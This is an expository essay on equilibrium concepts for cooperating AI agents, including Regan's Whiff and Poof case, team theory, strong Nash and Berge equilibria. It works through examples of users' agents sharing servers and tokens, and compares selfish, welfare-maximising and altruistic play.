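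Good will leaves the list of equilibria unchanged, but it changes how confident an agent must be that the other will contribute before it should contribute too. Let p be the probability that the other agent contributes. A selfish agent expects 9p from C and 7 + p from D, so it should contribute only if p is above 7/8. A welfare-maximising agent expects 8 + 10p from C and 14 − 6p from D, so it should contribute once p is above 3/8. An agent with no idea what its partner will do might contribute if it cares about both users, but not if it cares only about its own. In Hi-Lo, the threshold is 7/16 for either kind of agent.

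### Whiff and Poof

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) found the same gap in moral philosophy. Act-utilitarians hold that each person should do whatever has the best consequences, given what everyone else in fact does. Regan imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, each with a button. The world is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does, and neither person can influence the other.

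If both push, each acts rightly, since not pushing would have reduced the value from 10 to 0. If neither pushes, each also acts rightly, since pushing would have reduced it from 6 to 0. Both agents can therefore do what the theory requires and still produce an outcome 4 units worse than the best one. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate". Both agents must follow it to get the best result, but following it doesn't guarantee that result.

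Many readers feel that something must be wrong with the example. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that two rational, well-meaning people who understood a situation like this would act as if they had agreed. Regan replies that it may be obvious what they should do, but that act-utilitarianism doesn't make it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, act-utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push.

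It can be a mistake to argue that Whiff and Poof should do the same thing because they are in the same position, and so should both push because that is better than neither pushing. Suppose a game is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If both push, either of them could have raised the payoff to 4 by not pushing.

Whiff could also treat Poof's two actions as equally likely. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing 3, so Whiff pushes, and Poof does too by the same reasoning. But this depends on the particular numbers. Suppose the outcome when Whiff alone pushes is worth 5 instead of 0. Pushing is now worth 7.5 on average for Whiff and not pushing 3, so Whiff still pushes. For Poof, pushing is worth 5 and not pushing 5.5, so Poof does not push. They get 5, less than in either equilibrium.

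In a cleverer argument, Whiff reasons that Poof, being a good act-utilitarian, will match whatever Whiff does. Regan objects that this requires Poof to act rightly *whatever* Whiff does, which seems to mean that Whiff's choice determines Poof's. If both reason this way, each choice has to determine the other. But the argument works if one agent moves first and the other can see the move. Ada's agent could then send its half of the job to the fast server and count on Ben's agent to follow.

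Regan argues that even if Whiff and Poof could freely agree to push, this would not settle whether they both do. Each should keep the agreement if the other keeps it and break it if the other breaks it, so they both act rightly whether they both keep it or both break it. Regan rejects the reply that an agreement would make each expect the other to push, because the theory has so far given no reason to think an agreement would have any effect.

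This is logically fair, but probably too strict for agents built on language models, which have learned from human text what "I'll use the fast server" usually means. Goodwill also makes such messages easier to believe. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish agent that plans to choose D still wants its partner to contribute, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. It would promise to contribute whether or not it meant to, so its promise carries no information. A welfare-maximising agent that plans D gets 14 if its partner also chooses D and only 8 if the partner contributes, so it has no reason to mislead. An honest statement of what an agent plans to do, which is neither an offer nor a threat, can then be enough for the agents to coordinate.

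Regan also proves that agents with one common payoff can't be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent had a dominant action, and some other joint choice were better than everyone taking their dominant actions. If the agents switch from that better choice to their dominant actions one at a time, no switch can lower the common payoff. The final outcome is then at least as good as the starting one, which contradicts the assumption that the starting one was better. A common payoff therefore removes the social dilemma and leaves only the coordination problem.

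That problem can be worse in a large group. In one of Regan's cases, a hundred agents can produce a benefit worth 110 units if at least sixty take part, and each agent that stays out produces 1 unit. The best total is 150, when exactly sixty take part. If nobody takes part, the total is 100, and an agent that joined alone would lower it to 99.

Regan shows that crediting each participant with an equal share of the benefit would not fix this. If ninety-nine agents had already joined, the last one would get 1.1 units of credit for joining and 1 for staying out, so it would join even though the benefit doesn't depend on it. It would then be stable for everyone to take part, with a total of only 110 units. The best pattern would no longer be stable, because an outsider could get about 1.8 units of credit by joining. It would still be stable for nobody to take part. The optimum is guaranteed to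 be an equilibrium only if each agent counts the difference its own action makes to the total.

### Making the better equilibrium a principle

In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory of how players select among equilibria. It included the axiom that rational players will choose an equilibrium that *payoff-dominates* all the others, meaning that every player gets more in it than in any other equilibrium. In a common-payoff game with a single team optimum, the axiom implies that rational players will always choose that optimum.

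According to Colman and colleagues, Harsanyi and Selten adopted the axiom only provisionally and reluctantly, and acknowledged that it does not explain why rational players should choose such an equilibrium. This is a serious gap in a theory of rationality, but it matters much less to a developer, who can train every agent to follow the principle, so that each agent is right to expect it of the others. An agent that follows the principle can still get nothing if it meets an agent from elsewhere that doesn't follow it.

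The principle also gives no way to choose between two equally good equilibria. In another of Regan's examples, Charlotte and Emily can each take a shortcut across a lawn. The outcome is worth 10 if neither crosses, 11 if either crosses alone and 8 if both cross. Two agents that follow the same rule without randomising will either both cross or both stay off the lawn, so they can't reach 11.

Colman and colleagues observe that every other attempt to justify the better equilibrium in Hi-Lo changes the problem. Some authors repeat the game or let the players talk first. Others drop the assumption that players regard their choices as independent, which may be reasonable when the players are copies of one program. Theories of team reasoning change the question from "what should I do?" to "what should we do?". Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, argues that utilitarians need both kinds of reason.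 In Regan's solution, each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it does.

### Agents that know different things

So far, Ada's and Ben's agents have known the same facts. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory* for groups whose members share a goal but control different actions and have different information. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics places it between individual decision theory and game theory.

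In a team problem, agent i observes something, yᵢ, and follows a decision rule γᵢ that turns the observation into an action, γᵢ(yᵢ). If ω stands for everything uncertain about the world and P is the common payoff, the team wants rules that maximise

V(γ) = E[P(ω, γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ))].

The rules are *team-optimal* if no other set of rules gives a higher V. They are *person-by-person optimal* if no agent could raise V by changing only its own rule. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, notes that person-by-person optimality is the same as Nash equilibrium in a game with private information. Team-optimal rules are always person-by-person optimal, for the same reason that a team optimum is always a Nash equilibrium. *What Is Team Theory?* describes the main problem of the field as finding when person-by-person optimal rules are also team-optimal.

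Radner gave an answer in 1962. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, present the theorem in a later, more general form, for teams that minimise a cost. For a team that maximises a payoff, it needs the following:

- each action is a number or a list of numbers, free to vary continuously;
- in every state of the world, the payoff is differentiable and concave in all the actions taken together;
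- no agent's action affects what another agent observes;
- the expected payoff has an upper bound, and certain other expectations are finite.

Under these conditions, the rules are team-optimal if each agent's expected payoff, given what it has observed, has zero slope in its own action. Person-by-person optimal rules have zero slope, so the two kinds of optimum coincide.

A payoff is *concave* if its value halfway between any two joint choices is at least the average of its values at those two choices. A concave payoff has no second, lower peak. From any joint choice that falls short of the best, some small change raises the payoff, and because the payoff is smooth, at least one agent can raise it by changing only its own choice.

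For example, suppose Ada's job needs either 2 or 6 million tokens with equal probability, and so does Ben's, independently. Each agent sees only its own user's need, a or b, and chooses how many tokens to use, x or y. The night's allowance is 5 million, and the common payoff is minus the penalty

(x − a)² + (y − b)² + (x + y − 5)².

The best choice for Ada's agent is x = (a + 5 − E[y])/2, where E[y] is the average amount that Ben's agent uses. The formula for Ben's agent is the same with the roles swapped, and both formulas hold only if each agent uses 3 million tokens on average. Each agent therefore uses 2 million tokens when its user needs 2 million and 4 million when its user needs 6 million. Neither agent can improve the outcome by changing only its own rule, and by Radner's theorem no other pair of rules does better.

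The average penalty is then 7. It would fall to about 5.7 if each agent could see both needs, so "optimal" here means the best the team can do with the information each agent has. Ui notes that more information is always better for a team in this sense, although it can make players with different goals worse off.

The theorem does not cover Hi-Lo because no action lies halfway between two servers. Randomising adds actions in between, but the payoff is still not concave. If the agents choose H with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is 9pq + 7(1 − p)(1 − q). This equals 4 at p = q = 1/2, halfway between both choosing H and both choosing L, whereas a concave payoff would be at least 8 there, the average of 9 and 7.

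A hard limit on a shared resource can also leave agents stuck at a worse outcome, even when the payoff is concave. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents share 8 million tokens, and a job that uses x million is worth √x. If Ada's agent uses all 8 million, the total is about 2.8. Neither agent can raise the total alone, because Ben's agent has no tokens left to use and Ada's agent would only lower the total by using fewer. If each agent used 4 million, the total would be 4.

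A price can remove this trap, if someone works out what it should be. If each agent subtracts 1/4 from its payoff for every million tokens it uses, each does best by using 4 million, whatever the other does. Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, prove that such prices exist for a broad class of concave team problems, including ones where an agent's limit depends on what earlier agents used. They also derive "shadow prices on information", which apply to the limits on what each agent knows.

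Many real systems also violate the requirement that no agent's action affects what another observes. If Ben's agent reads a job queue that Ada's agent has already filled, Ada's agent may choose its jobs partly to signal what it knows. The payoff may then not be concave in the agents' decision rules, even if it is concave in their actions. This problem often disappears if Ben's agent also sees everything that Ada's agent knew when it acted, because Ada's agent then has nothing to signal.

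Without such structure, even a central designer may struggle to find the optimum. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Letting agents move together

Another way to exclude the worse outcome in Hi-Lo is to use a stricter definition of stability. A joint choice is a *strong Nash equilibrium* if no group of agents, of any size, can make all its members better off by changing their actions together while the other agents keep theirs fixed. Both agents choosing L fails this test, because they could switch to H together and get 9 each instead of 7.

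In any common-payoff game, the strong Nash equilibria are exactly the team optima. No group can improve on the highest possible payoff, and all the agents together can move to the optimum from any lower payoff. Regan proves a similar result for act-utilitarians. If a whole group is doing the best it can, so is every smaller group within it, given what the others do.

With selfish agents, a game may have no strong Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players would do better if they switched to cooperation together.

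This concept assumes that agents can move jointly, which is a problem when they do not bargain. To leave the slow server together, each agent must expect the other to leave at the same moment, and they lacked that expectation to begin with. Common training or a shared instruction can supply it.

An instruction works only if it reaches enough of the agents. In Regan's hundred-agent case, when nobody is taking part, no group smaller than sixty can gain by joining. Instructing sixty agents to take part would raise the total from 100 to 150, but instructing only fifty-nine would lower it to 41.

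## What is a Berge equilibrium, and when does one exist?

At a Berge equilibrium, the other agents cannot raise any one agent's payoff while that agent's action stays fixed, even if they all change their actions together. This makes the outcome stable for altruistic agents, who have a reason to leave an outcome if they could do more for somebody else, but not merely because they could raise their own users' payoffs.

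### Where the concept came from

The French mathematician Claude Berge published the idea in a 1957 book on games with many players. He described a case in which one of two groups of players does the best it can for the other. According to Colman and colleagues, the economist Martin Shubik reviewed the book in *Econometrica* and told economists that it would be of little direct interest to them, which may be why English-speaking researchers neglected it. A Russian translation came out in 1961. In 1985, V. I. Zhukovskii turned Berge's idea into the definition researchers use now, in which everybody else helps a single player.

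For about two decades, nearly all the research was in Russian. Interest spread after 2004, when Abalo and Kostreva published theorems about which ordinary games have a Berge equilibrium. Nessah, Larbani and Tazdaït showed in 2007 that these theorems were wrong, because their conditions do not guarantee an equilibrium. Proving that an equilibrium exists is still the hard part of the theory.

### The definition

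A joint choice s* is a Berge equilibrium if, for every agent i and every joint action t₋ᵢ of the other agents,

pᵢ(s*) ≥ pᵢ(s*ᵢ, t₋ᵢ).

The condition for a Nash equilibrium is pᵢ(s*) ≥ pᵢ(tᵢ, s*₋ᵢ), which compares agent i's payoff at s* with its payoff when it alone changes its action. Berge's condition keeps agent i's action fixed and compares its payoff at s* with its payoff under every combination of actions by the rest of the group.

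In Ada and Ben's original game, mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium. If Ada's agent cooperates, Ben's agent gives Ada 20 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperating is the best it can do for her. The same is true with the names reversed. No other outcome is a Berge equilibrium, because every other outcome has at least one defector, and a defector could always raise the other user's payoff by 15 by switching to cooperation.

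Larbani and Zhukovskii interpret this definition as the Golden Rule. Each agent would like the others to maximise its payoff, and it does the same for them.

Whether an outcome is a Berge equilibrium doesn't depend on what an agent could do for its own user. Ada's agent could get 25 instead of 20 by defecting, but that doesn't affect whether mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium. Zhukovskii's student Konstantin Vaisman found that a Berge equilibrium can even give an agent less than it could guarantee itself no matter what the others did, and he proposed a stricter version that excludes such cases.

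Berge's condition also becomes much more demanding as the group grows. Suppose every agent has two actions. To test for a Nash equilibrium, you compare each agent's payoff with one alternative, whatever the size of the group. To test for a Berge equilibrium, you compare it with one alternative in a group of two, seven in a group of four and 32,767 in a group of sixteen.

### Two agents can swap payoffs

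With two agents, the Berge equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the dual game, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let a be the action of Ada's agent and b the action of Ben's. The joint choice (a*, b*) is a Berge equilibrium if

- p_Ada(a*, b*) ≥ p_Ada(a*, b) for every b, and
- p_Ben(a*, b*) ≥ p_Ben(a, b*) for every a.

In the dual game, Ben's agent maximises Ada's payoff and Ada's agent maximises Ben's. The first line therefore means that Ben's agent cannot gain by changing b alone, and the second means that Ada's agent cannot gain by changing a alone. Both lines hold if and only if the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium of the dual game.

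The argument still works if the agents randomise, with expected payoffs in place of payoffs. Nash's existence theorem guarantees that the dual of a finite game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, so every finite two-player game has a mixed-strategy Berge equilibrium.

Some games have a Berge equilibrium only if the agents randomise. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents each choose one of two servers for their user's job. Ada's job succeeds only if it has a server to itself, and Ben's succeeds only if it runs on the same server as Ada's. If the agents choose the same server, Ada's job fails, and Ben's agent could prevent that by switching servers. If they choose different servers, Ben's job fails, and Ada's agent could prevent that by switching. So no pair of definite choices is a Berge equilibrium. If both agents choose by tossing a fair coin, each job succeeds half the time and neither agent can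 improve the other user's chances, so this is a Berge equilibrium. This game is Matching Pennies, which Haller uses as an example of a game with neither a Nash nor a Berge equilibrium unless the players randomise.

Colman and colleagues showed that all twelve types of symmetric game with two players, two actions each and no ties between outcomes have a Berge equilibrium without randomising. In six of them the Berge and Nash equilibria are the same, but in the Stag Hunt they differ. The only Berge equilibrium there is for both agents to contribute, because contributing always gives the other user more (9 instead of 0, or 8 instead of 7). Two altruistic agents would therefore contribute even if neither was confident that the other would, whereas welfare-maximising agents need that confidence.

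### Finding Berge equilibria in a table

A larger group needs a different method, since there is no single partner to swap payoffs with. Musy, Pottier and Tazdaït (2012), in *A new theorem to find Berge equilibria*, supply one that does not go through Nash equilibrium at all. It rests on the *best support* for an action, which is the counterpart of a best response. For each action sᵢ that agent i might take, the best support is whatever joint action of the others gives agent i the most:

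BSᵢ(sᵢ) = the joint actions s₋ᵢ that maximise pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

A joint choice is a Berge equilibrium if, for every agent, the others' actions are a best support for that agent's action, meaning that no other combination of their actions would earn the agent more from it. An action can have several best supports if they tie. You can find all the equilibria in which no agent randomises by taking each agent in turn and marking, for each of its actions, the outcomes in which that action earns the agent the most. Any outcome marked for every agent is a Berge equilibrium.

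Corley and Kwain state the same test numerically. They define an agent's *disappointment* at an outcome as the highest payoff it could have received while keeping its own action, minus the payoff it gets. An outcome is a Berge equilibrium exactly when every agent's disappointment is zero.

*Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games* (Sawicki, Pykacz and Bytner, 2019) applies this test to two tennis players and their trainer. Each player either trains for fun or works hard. The trainer takes either a fixed wage or one that depends on results. The players have no effect on each other. A trainer paid by results does best when exactly one player works hard, because training two hard workers is exhausting. Each cell lists the payoffs for the first player, the second player and the trainer, in that order.

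| First player, second player | Trainer's wage | Payoffs | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| fun, fun | fixed | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| fun, hard | fixed | 2, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| hard, fun | fixed | 3, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| hard, hard | fixed | 3, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| fun, fun | results | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| fun, hard | results | 1, 4, 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| hard, fun | results | 4, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 0 |
| hard, hard | results | 4, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

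Only the first row has no disappointment, so it is the only Berge equilibrium in which nobody randomises. This is odd, because if both players worked hard for the trainer on a fixed wage, each would get 3 instead of 2, and the trainer would lose nothing. But a player who trains for fun can never get more than 2, so a payoff of 2 does not disappoint that player. A player who works hard could get 4 if the trainer switched to results pay, so a payoff of 3 is disappointing.

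Colman and colleagues had earlier found a method that does use Nash equilibrium. For each agent, they set up a two-player game between that agent and a team of all the others. The agent maximises the sum of the others' payoffs, and the team maximises the agent's payoff. Colman and colleagues prove that a joint choice is a Berge equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of every one of these two-player games.

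This theorem implies that every Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among altruistic agents. The single agent in each two-player game behaves like an altruistic agent, so at a Berge equilibrium every altruistic agent is already making a best response. The converse holds for two agents but can fail for three, because the team in these games chooses its actions jointly, whereas altruistic agents choose separately.

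### Three agents may have no Berge equilibrium

Suppose a third user, Cara, joins Ada and Ben, and each of the three agents picks 0 or 1. Call the choices of Ada's, Ben's and Cara's agents s₁, s₂ and s₃. The users' payoffs are

- Ada: s₁ + s₂ + s₃
- Ben: s₁ + s₂ − s₃
- Cara: s₁ − s₂ + s₃

Haller uses this game, a special case of one that Nessah, Larbani and Tazdaït published in 2007. For example, s₃ could be the version of a shared software library that Cara's agent installs, where Ada's code needs the new version and Ben's needs the old one.

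Cara's agent must choose 1 to give Ada the best support and 0 to give Ben the best support. It cannot do both, so the game has no Berge equilibrium. Ben's agent has the same problem, because Ada needs it to choose 1 and Cara needs it to choose 0.

Randomising does not create a Berge equilibrium here. If Cara's agent chooses 1 with probability z, this adds z to Ada's expected payoff and subtracts z from Ben's. An equilibrium would require both z = 1, to make Ada as well off as possible, and z = 0, to do the same for Ben.

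*Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* (Pykacz, Bytner and Frackiewicz, 2018) gives another three-player game with no Berge equilibrium, randomised or not. The paper presents the game as a table of payoffs, but it amounts to one in which each agent has one unit and must give it to one of the other two users. A user's payoff is the number of units that user receives.

Ada can receive up to two units, whatever her own agent does with its unit. At a Berge equilibrium, the other agents do the best they can for her, so she must receive two. The same is true of Ben and Cara, which would take six units in total, but the agents have only three to give. Randomising doesn't change the expected total, so no Berge equilibrium exists even if the agents randomise.

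In their review, Larbani and Zhukovskii listed an open problem about whether every finite game with more than two players has a Berge equilibrium. Pykacz and colleagues wrote their paper to solve it, although the game in which Ada, Ben and Cara each choose 0 or 1 would have been enough as a counterexample.

Both games fail because one agent's action affects two others, who may need different things from it. This conflict can't arise with two agents, since each has only one other to help. The swapping trick also fails with more than two players. Haller reports a proof by Pottier and Nessah that no similar transformation of the payoffs then turns Berge equilibria into Nash equilibria in every game.

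Three altruistic agents can still reach stable outcomes in these games. In the gift game, no agent can affect its own user's payoff, and the three payoffs always add up to three, so no agent can affect the sum of the other two users' payoffs either. Every outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium among altruistic agents. In the game with the software library, Ada's agent adds 2 to the other two users' total payoff by choosing 1, while Ben's and Cara's agents cannot change the total for the other two users. Any outcome in which Ada's agent chooses 1 is therefore stable.

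More generally, a finite game stays finite when its players are altruistic, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if they can randomise. But there may be no outcome at which every user gets the best possible support. Requiring one seems unreasonable when the agents act separately and their users compete for the same help. Altruistic agents can weigh one user's loss against another's gain, which Berge's condition never allows.

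### When one is sure to exist

The conflict disappears if each agent has a helpful action, meaning one that is best for every other user whatever anyone else does. If all the agents take their helpful actions, the result is a Berge equilibrium. This is because, when Ada's agent takes its helpful action, switching the other agents to theirs one at a time never lowers her payoff, whatever they were doing before. She therefore does at least as well once they have all switched.

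Many social dilemmas fit this description. In a three-player example from Colman and colleagues, an agent earns 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, and then everyone loses 1 for each agent that defects. Each user gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect. Defecting takes 1 from each other user, so cooperating is the helpful action for every agent, and universal cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium. The same would hold for Ada's and Ben's agents in a bigger group if holding back minor jobs helped everyone else. If the tokens an agent gives up can go to only one other user, the group is closer to the gift game.

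Other conditions guarantee that a Berge equilibrium exists. Keskin and Sağlam (2015), in *On the Existence of Berge Equilibrium*, define a class of "Berge-modular" games and prove that the Berge equilibria of such a game form a complete lattice. At least one equilibrium therefore exists, and the equilibria can be ordered so that one is the highest and one the lowest. Corley (2015), in *A Mixed Cooperative Dual to the Nash Equilibrium*, extends the concept to randomised choices and gives conditions under which a randomised equilibrium exists. Pykacz and colleagues complain that many papers on Berge equilibria never state whether they allow randomising, so readers have to work out what each existence result covers.

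### Randomised equilibria are rare and hard to find

Once you have the table of payoffs, it is easy to check for equilibria in which no agent randomises. Sixteen agents with two actions each have 65,536 possible outcomes, and the best-support method needs about a million payoffs, which a computer can process quickly.

With three or more agents, there are usually no Berge equilibria in which everyone randomises. Sawicki and colleagues explain why for agents with two actions each. Suppose all three agents randomise, and Ada's agent chooses its first action with probability x. The other two agents can combine their actions in four ways, so Ada's expected payoff is a weighted average of four numbers, one for each combination. At a Berge equilibrium, none of the four can be higher than the average, because the others could then help her more by choosing that combination for certain. If none is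 above the average, none can be below it either, so all four must be equal. The single unknown x therefore has to make four payoffs equal, and similar conditions apply to Ben's and Cara's agents.

Sawicki and colleagues built a three-agent game with a Berge equilibrium in which the agents choose their first actions with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 3/5. Their expected payoffs are 5, 3 and 0. Changing any one payoff in the table would destroy the equilibrium. With sixteen agents, each probability would have to make 32,768 payoffs equal.

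In other equilibria, only some of the agents randomise. To find those, Sawicki and colleagues' algorithm considers every way of dividing the agents into those that randomise and those that do not. There are 6 ways with three agents and 65,534 with sixteen.

No efficient method is likely to find a Berge equilibrium in every game. Nahhas, in *Some New Results for Equilibria of N-Person Games*, proves that finding a randomised Berge equilibrium is NP-complete for three or more players. The general team problem is also NP-hard. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, looks for moral solution concepts that software agents could compute, and treats both this result and the lack of guaranteed existence as drawbacks of Berge equilibrium.

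NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a systematic method can still be useful for small games. *Berge Equilibria* (Riedel and Torrente, 2025) rewrites the definition as a system of polynomial equations in the agents' probabilities. It then uses Gröbner bases to put the system in a form that shows whether it has solutions and what they are, roughly as elimination does for linear equations. This method covers games in which agents have more than two actions. The paper also proves that if a game has a Berge equilibrium in which every agent gives positive probability to all its actions, then the game belongs to a "determinantal variety", a set of games whose payoffs make certain determinants equal to zero.

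### When the agents share one payoff

Welfare-maximising agents avoid the existence problem. They all maximise the same function P, so Berge's condition becomes

P(s*) ≥ P(s*ᵢ, t₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every joint action t₋ᵢ of the others.

A team optimum is always a Berge equilibrium, because no change of actions can raise the shared payoff P above its maximum. Every finite common-payoff game therefore has a Berge equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

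In these games, every Berge equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Suppose only Ben's agent changes its action. Under Berge's condition, no change by the other agents can raise P while Ada's agent keeps its action, so Ben's agent cannot raise P alone. The same reasoning applies to any group that leaves out at least one agent. Only a joint change by all the agents could therefore raise P above its value at a Berge equilibrium in a common-payoff game.

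In a two-player common-payoff game, the Berge and Nash equilibria are identical, because the group that leaves out one agent has only one member and the game is its own dual. In Hi-Lo, for example, both agents choosing the slow server is a Berge equilibrium, and so is the poor randomised equilibrium.

When three agents share a payoff, the Berge condition is stricter than the Nash condition. Suppose a joint job is worth 9 if at least two agents choose the fast server, 0 if only one does, and 7 if all three choose the slow server. All three choosing the slow server is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone would cut the payoff to 0, but it is not a Berge equilibrium, because two agents switching together would raise it to 9.

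But suppose the job needs all three agents on the same server, as in a three-player Hi-Lo. The payoff is 9 if they all choose the fast server, 7 if they all choose the slow one and 0 otherwise. If all three choose the slow server, a switch by any one or two of them would cut the payoff from 7 to 0, so this inferior outcome is a Berge equilibrium. In the randomised Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses the fast server with a probability of about 0.47, and the expected payoff is about 2. This is not a Berge equilibrium, because two agents could raise the expected payoff to about 4.2 by both choosing the fast server for certain.

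An inferior outcome can be a Berge equilibrium only if no agent is already doing its part in any team optimum. If one agent were, the others could reach that optimum by doing their own parts, without that agent changing its action. In three-player Hi-Lo, an agent on the slow server rules out the best result for everybody. Regan's hundred-agent case is different, because the best result needs forty agents to stay out. When nobody takes part, those forty are already doing their part, so this outcome, though a Nash equilibrium, is not a Berge equilibrium.

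## Does playing for the other agents' benefit leave everyone better off?

In Ada and Ben's original game, two selfish agents earn their users 10 each and two altruistic agents earn them 20 each. Supporters of Berge equilibrium usually use games like this one to argue for it. In other games, though, two altruistic agents leave both users worse off than two selfish agents would.

### One ticket for two people

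Haller describes a couple who own a single ticket for a sold-out Garth Brooks concert. Each decides whether to go out or stay in without seeing the other's choice. If both go out, they have dinner and visit a disco, which is worth 4 to each. If both stay in, they share an evening at home, worth 3 to each. If only one goes out, that person uses the ticket and gets 8, while the other stays home alone and gets 2.

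| | Second person goes out | Second person stays in |
|---|---|---|
| **First person goes out** | 4, 4 | 8, 2 |
| **First person stays in** | 2, 8 | 3, 3 |

Two selfish people both go out, because each gets 4 instead of 2 by going out if the partner goes out, and 8 instead of 3 if the partner stays in. Two altruists both stay in, because staying in gives the partner 8 instead of 4 if the partner goes out, and 3 instead of 2 if the partner stays in. The selfish couple therefore get 4 each, and the altruistic couple get 3 each.

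Staying in is a favour, but its value depends on what the partner does. If the partner goes out, the agent who stays in gives up 2 and the partner gains 4. If the partner also stays in, the agent gives up 5 and the partner gains only 1. An altruist ignores its own loss, so it stays in either way.

A mixed couple produces more in total than either matched couple. The selfish partner goes to the concert and gets a material payoff of 8, while the altruist stays at home and gets 2. Haller credits the altruist with 8 as well, because she cares only about her partner's evening.

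The total payoff is 10 if exactly one person goes out, 8 if both do and 6 if neither does. Two welfare-maximisers therefore want exactly one to go, but the game gives them no way to decide who. If they can't settle that, each can go out with probability 2/3. The expected total is then about 8.7, still more than the selfish couple's 8.

The altruists' bad result, in which both stay in, requires extreme altruism. Suppose each person maximises their own payoff plus λ times the partner's. Both going out is stable as long as λ is at most 1/2. When λ is between 1/2 and 5, the only stable outcomes without randomising are the two in which exactly one person goes out. Both staying in is stable only if λ is at least 5, which means each person gives the partner's payoff at least five times the weight of their own.

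### Where Berge play helps and where it hurts

The concert game is the dual of a prisoner's dilemma, meaning the same game with the two players' payoffs swapped. Swapping the payoffs again gives back the original game. So for every two-player game in which altruists do better than selfish players, there is a dual game in which altruists do worse by the same amount. A general argument for altruism therefore needs a premise about which games the agents are likely to face.

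Haller sorts the twelve types of symmetric game with two players, two actions and no ties by how their Nash and Berge equilibria overlap. Comparing the payoffs gives the following results for equilibria in which nobody randomises.

| Type of game | Equilibria | Effect of moving from Nash to Berge play |
|---|---|---|
| Six types | Nash and Berge the same | None |
| Prisoner's dilemma | One Nash, a different Berge | Both players gain |
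| Its dual, such as the concert game | One Nash, a different Berge | Both players lose |
| Stag Hunt | Two Nash, one of them Berge | The worse equilibrium disappears |
| Its dual | Two Berge, one of them Nash | A worse equilibrium appears |
| Chicken | Two Nash, a different Berge | One player gains and the other loses |
| Its dual | One Nash, two different Berge | One player gains and the other loses |

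In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each most wants to keep going while the other swerves. At a Nash equilibrium, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. At the Berge equilibrium both swerve, which is worse for the driver who would have kept going at the Nash equilibrium.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, no change of play can benefit both.

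With three agents, Berge equilibrium can select the worst Nash equilibrium. Haller starts from the game in which Ada's, Ben's and Cara's agents each choose 0 or 1, which has no Berge equilibrium. Its only Nash equilibrium is for all three to choose 1, which gives the users 3, 1 and 1. Haller adds a third action, 2. Each user gets 1/2 if all three agents choose 2, and −2 if only one or two of them do. All choosing 2 is now a second Nash equilibrium and the only Berge equilibrium, although every user gets more when all choose 1. Three altruistic agents that act separately would not necessarily all choose 2, because all choosing 1 is still stable for them.

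Berge play can also add a bad stable outcome to a game that had none under selfish play. Suppose each agent can switch a service on or off. Ada gets 1 if her own agent switches on. Ben and Cara each get 1 if both their own agent and Ada's switch on. Selfish agents all switch on, and each user gets 1. That is a Berge equilibrium too, but so is the outcome in which every agent stays off and every user gets 0, because no agent can help another user whose own agent is off. Altruistic agents can get stuck there, since an agent that switches on alone helps only its own user. This is a serious defect in an assistant, because there are many things that only a user's own agent can do for that user.

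Haller also constructs a game in which the only Nash equilibrium gives each player −2, and a further Berge equilibrium leaves both better off, with payoffs of 0 and 4.

Both the Nash and the Berge equilibrium can leave every player worse off than other available outcomes would. In another of Haller's games, the Nash equilibrium gives each player 3 and the Berge equilibrium gives each player 4, but four other outcomes give one player 8 and the other 6. None of the four is an equilibrium of either kind. Selfish players keep moving among them because whoever has 6 wants 8, and altruists do the same because whoever has 8 wants the other to have it. Welfare-maximisers would be content with any of the four, since each gives a total of 14.

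### Choosing the rule to suit the game

If Berge play helps in some games and hurts in others, agents could use it only where it helps. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2011), in *How to play the games?*, suggest that people already follow a Nash rule in competitive situations and a Berge rule in cooperative ones, always with their own success in mind. In experiments, people usually play the Nash equilibrium of zero-sum games, but on average about half of them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. This evidence is indirect, as Haller knew of no experiment designed to test Berge equilibrium itself.

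A trust game illustrates the idea. The first player chooses whether to trust the second, and if not, both get 0. If the first player trusts and the second honours that trust, each gets 2. If the second exploits it, the first loses 1 and the second gets 4. A selfish second player would exploit the trust, so a selfish first player doesn't trust, and both get 0. Under the Berge rule, the first player trusts and the second honours the trust, so each gets 2.

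Whether players do better with the Berge rule than with the Nash rule depends on how well they recognise each other. Suppose half of all players follow the Berge rule, but only with partners they believe also follow it, and each player is equally likely to move first or second. Let r be the probability that two Berge players recognise each other, and m the probability that a Berge player mistakes a Nash player for a fellow Berge player. A Berge player's expected payoff is then r − m/4, and a Nash player's is m. The Berge player does better if r is more than 1.25 times m, so players who can't tell the two types apart do better with the Nash rule. Courtois and colleagues find that the Nash rule is always the better choice in a game with the same order of payoffs as the concert game.

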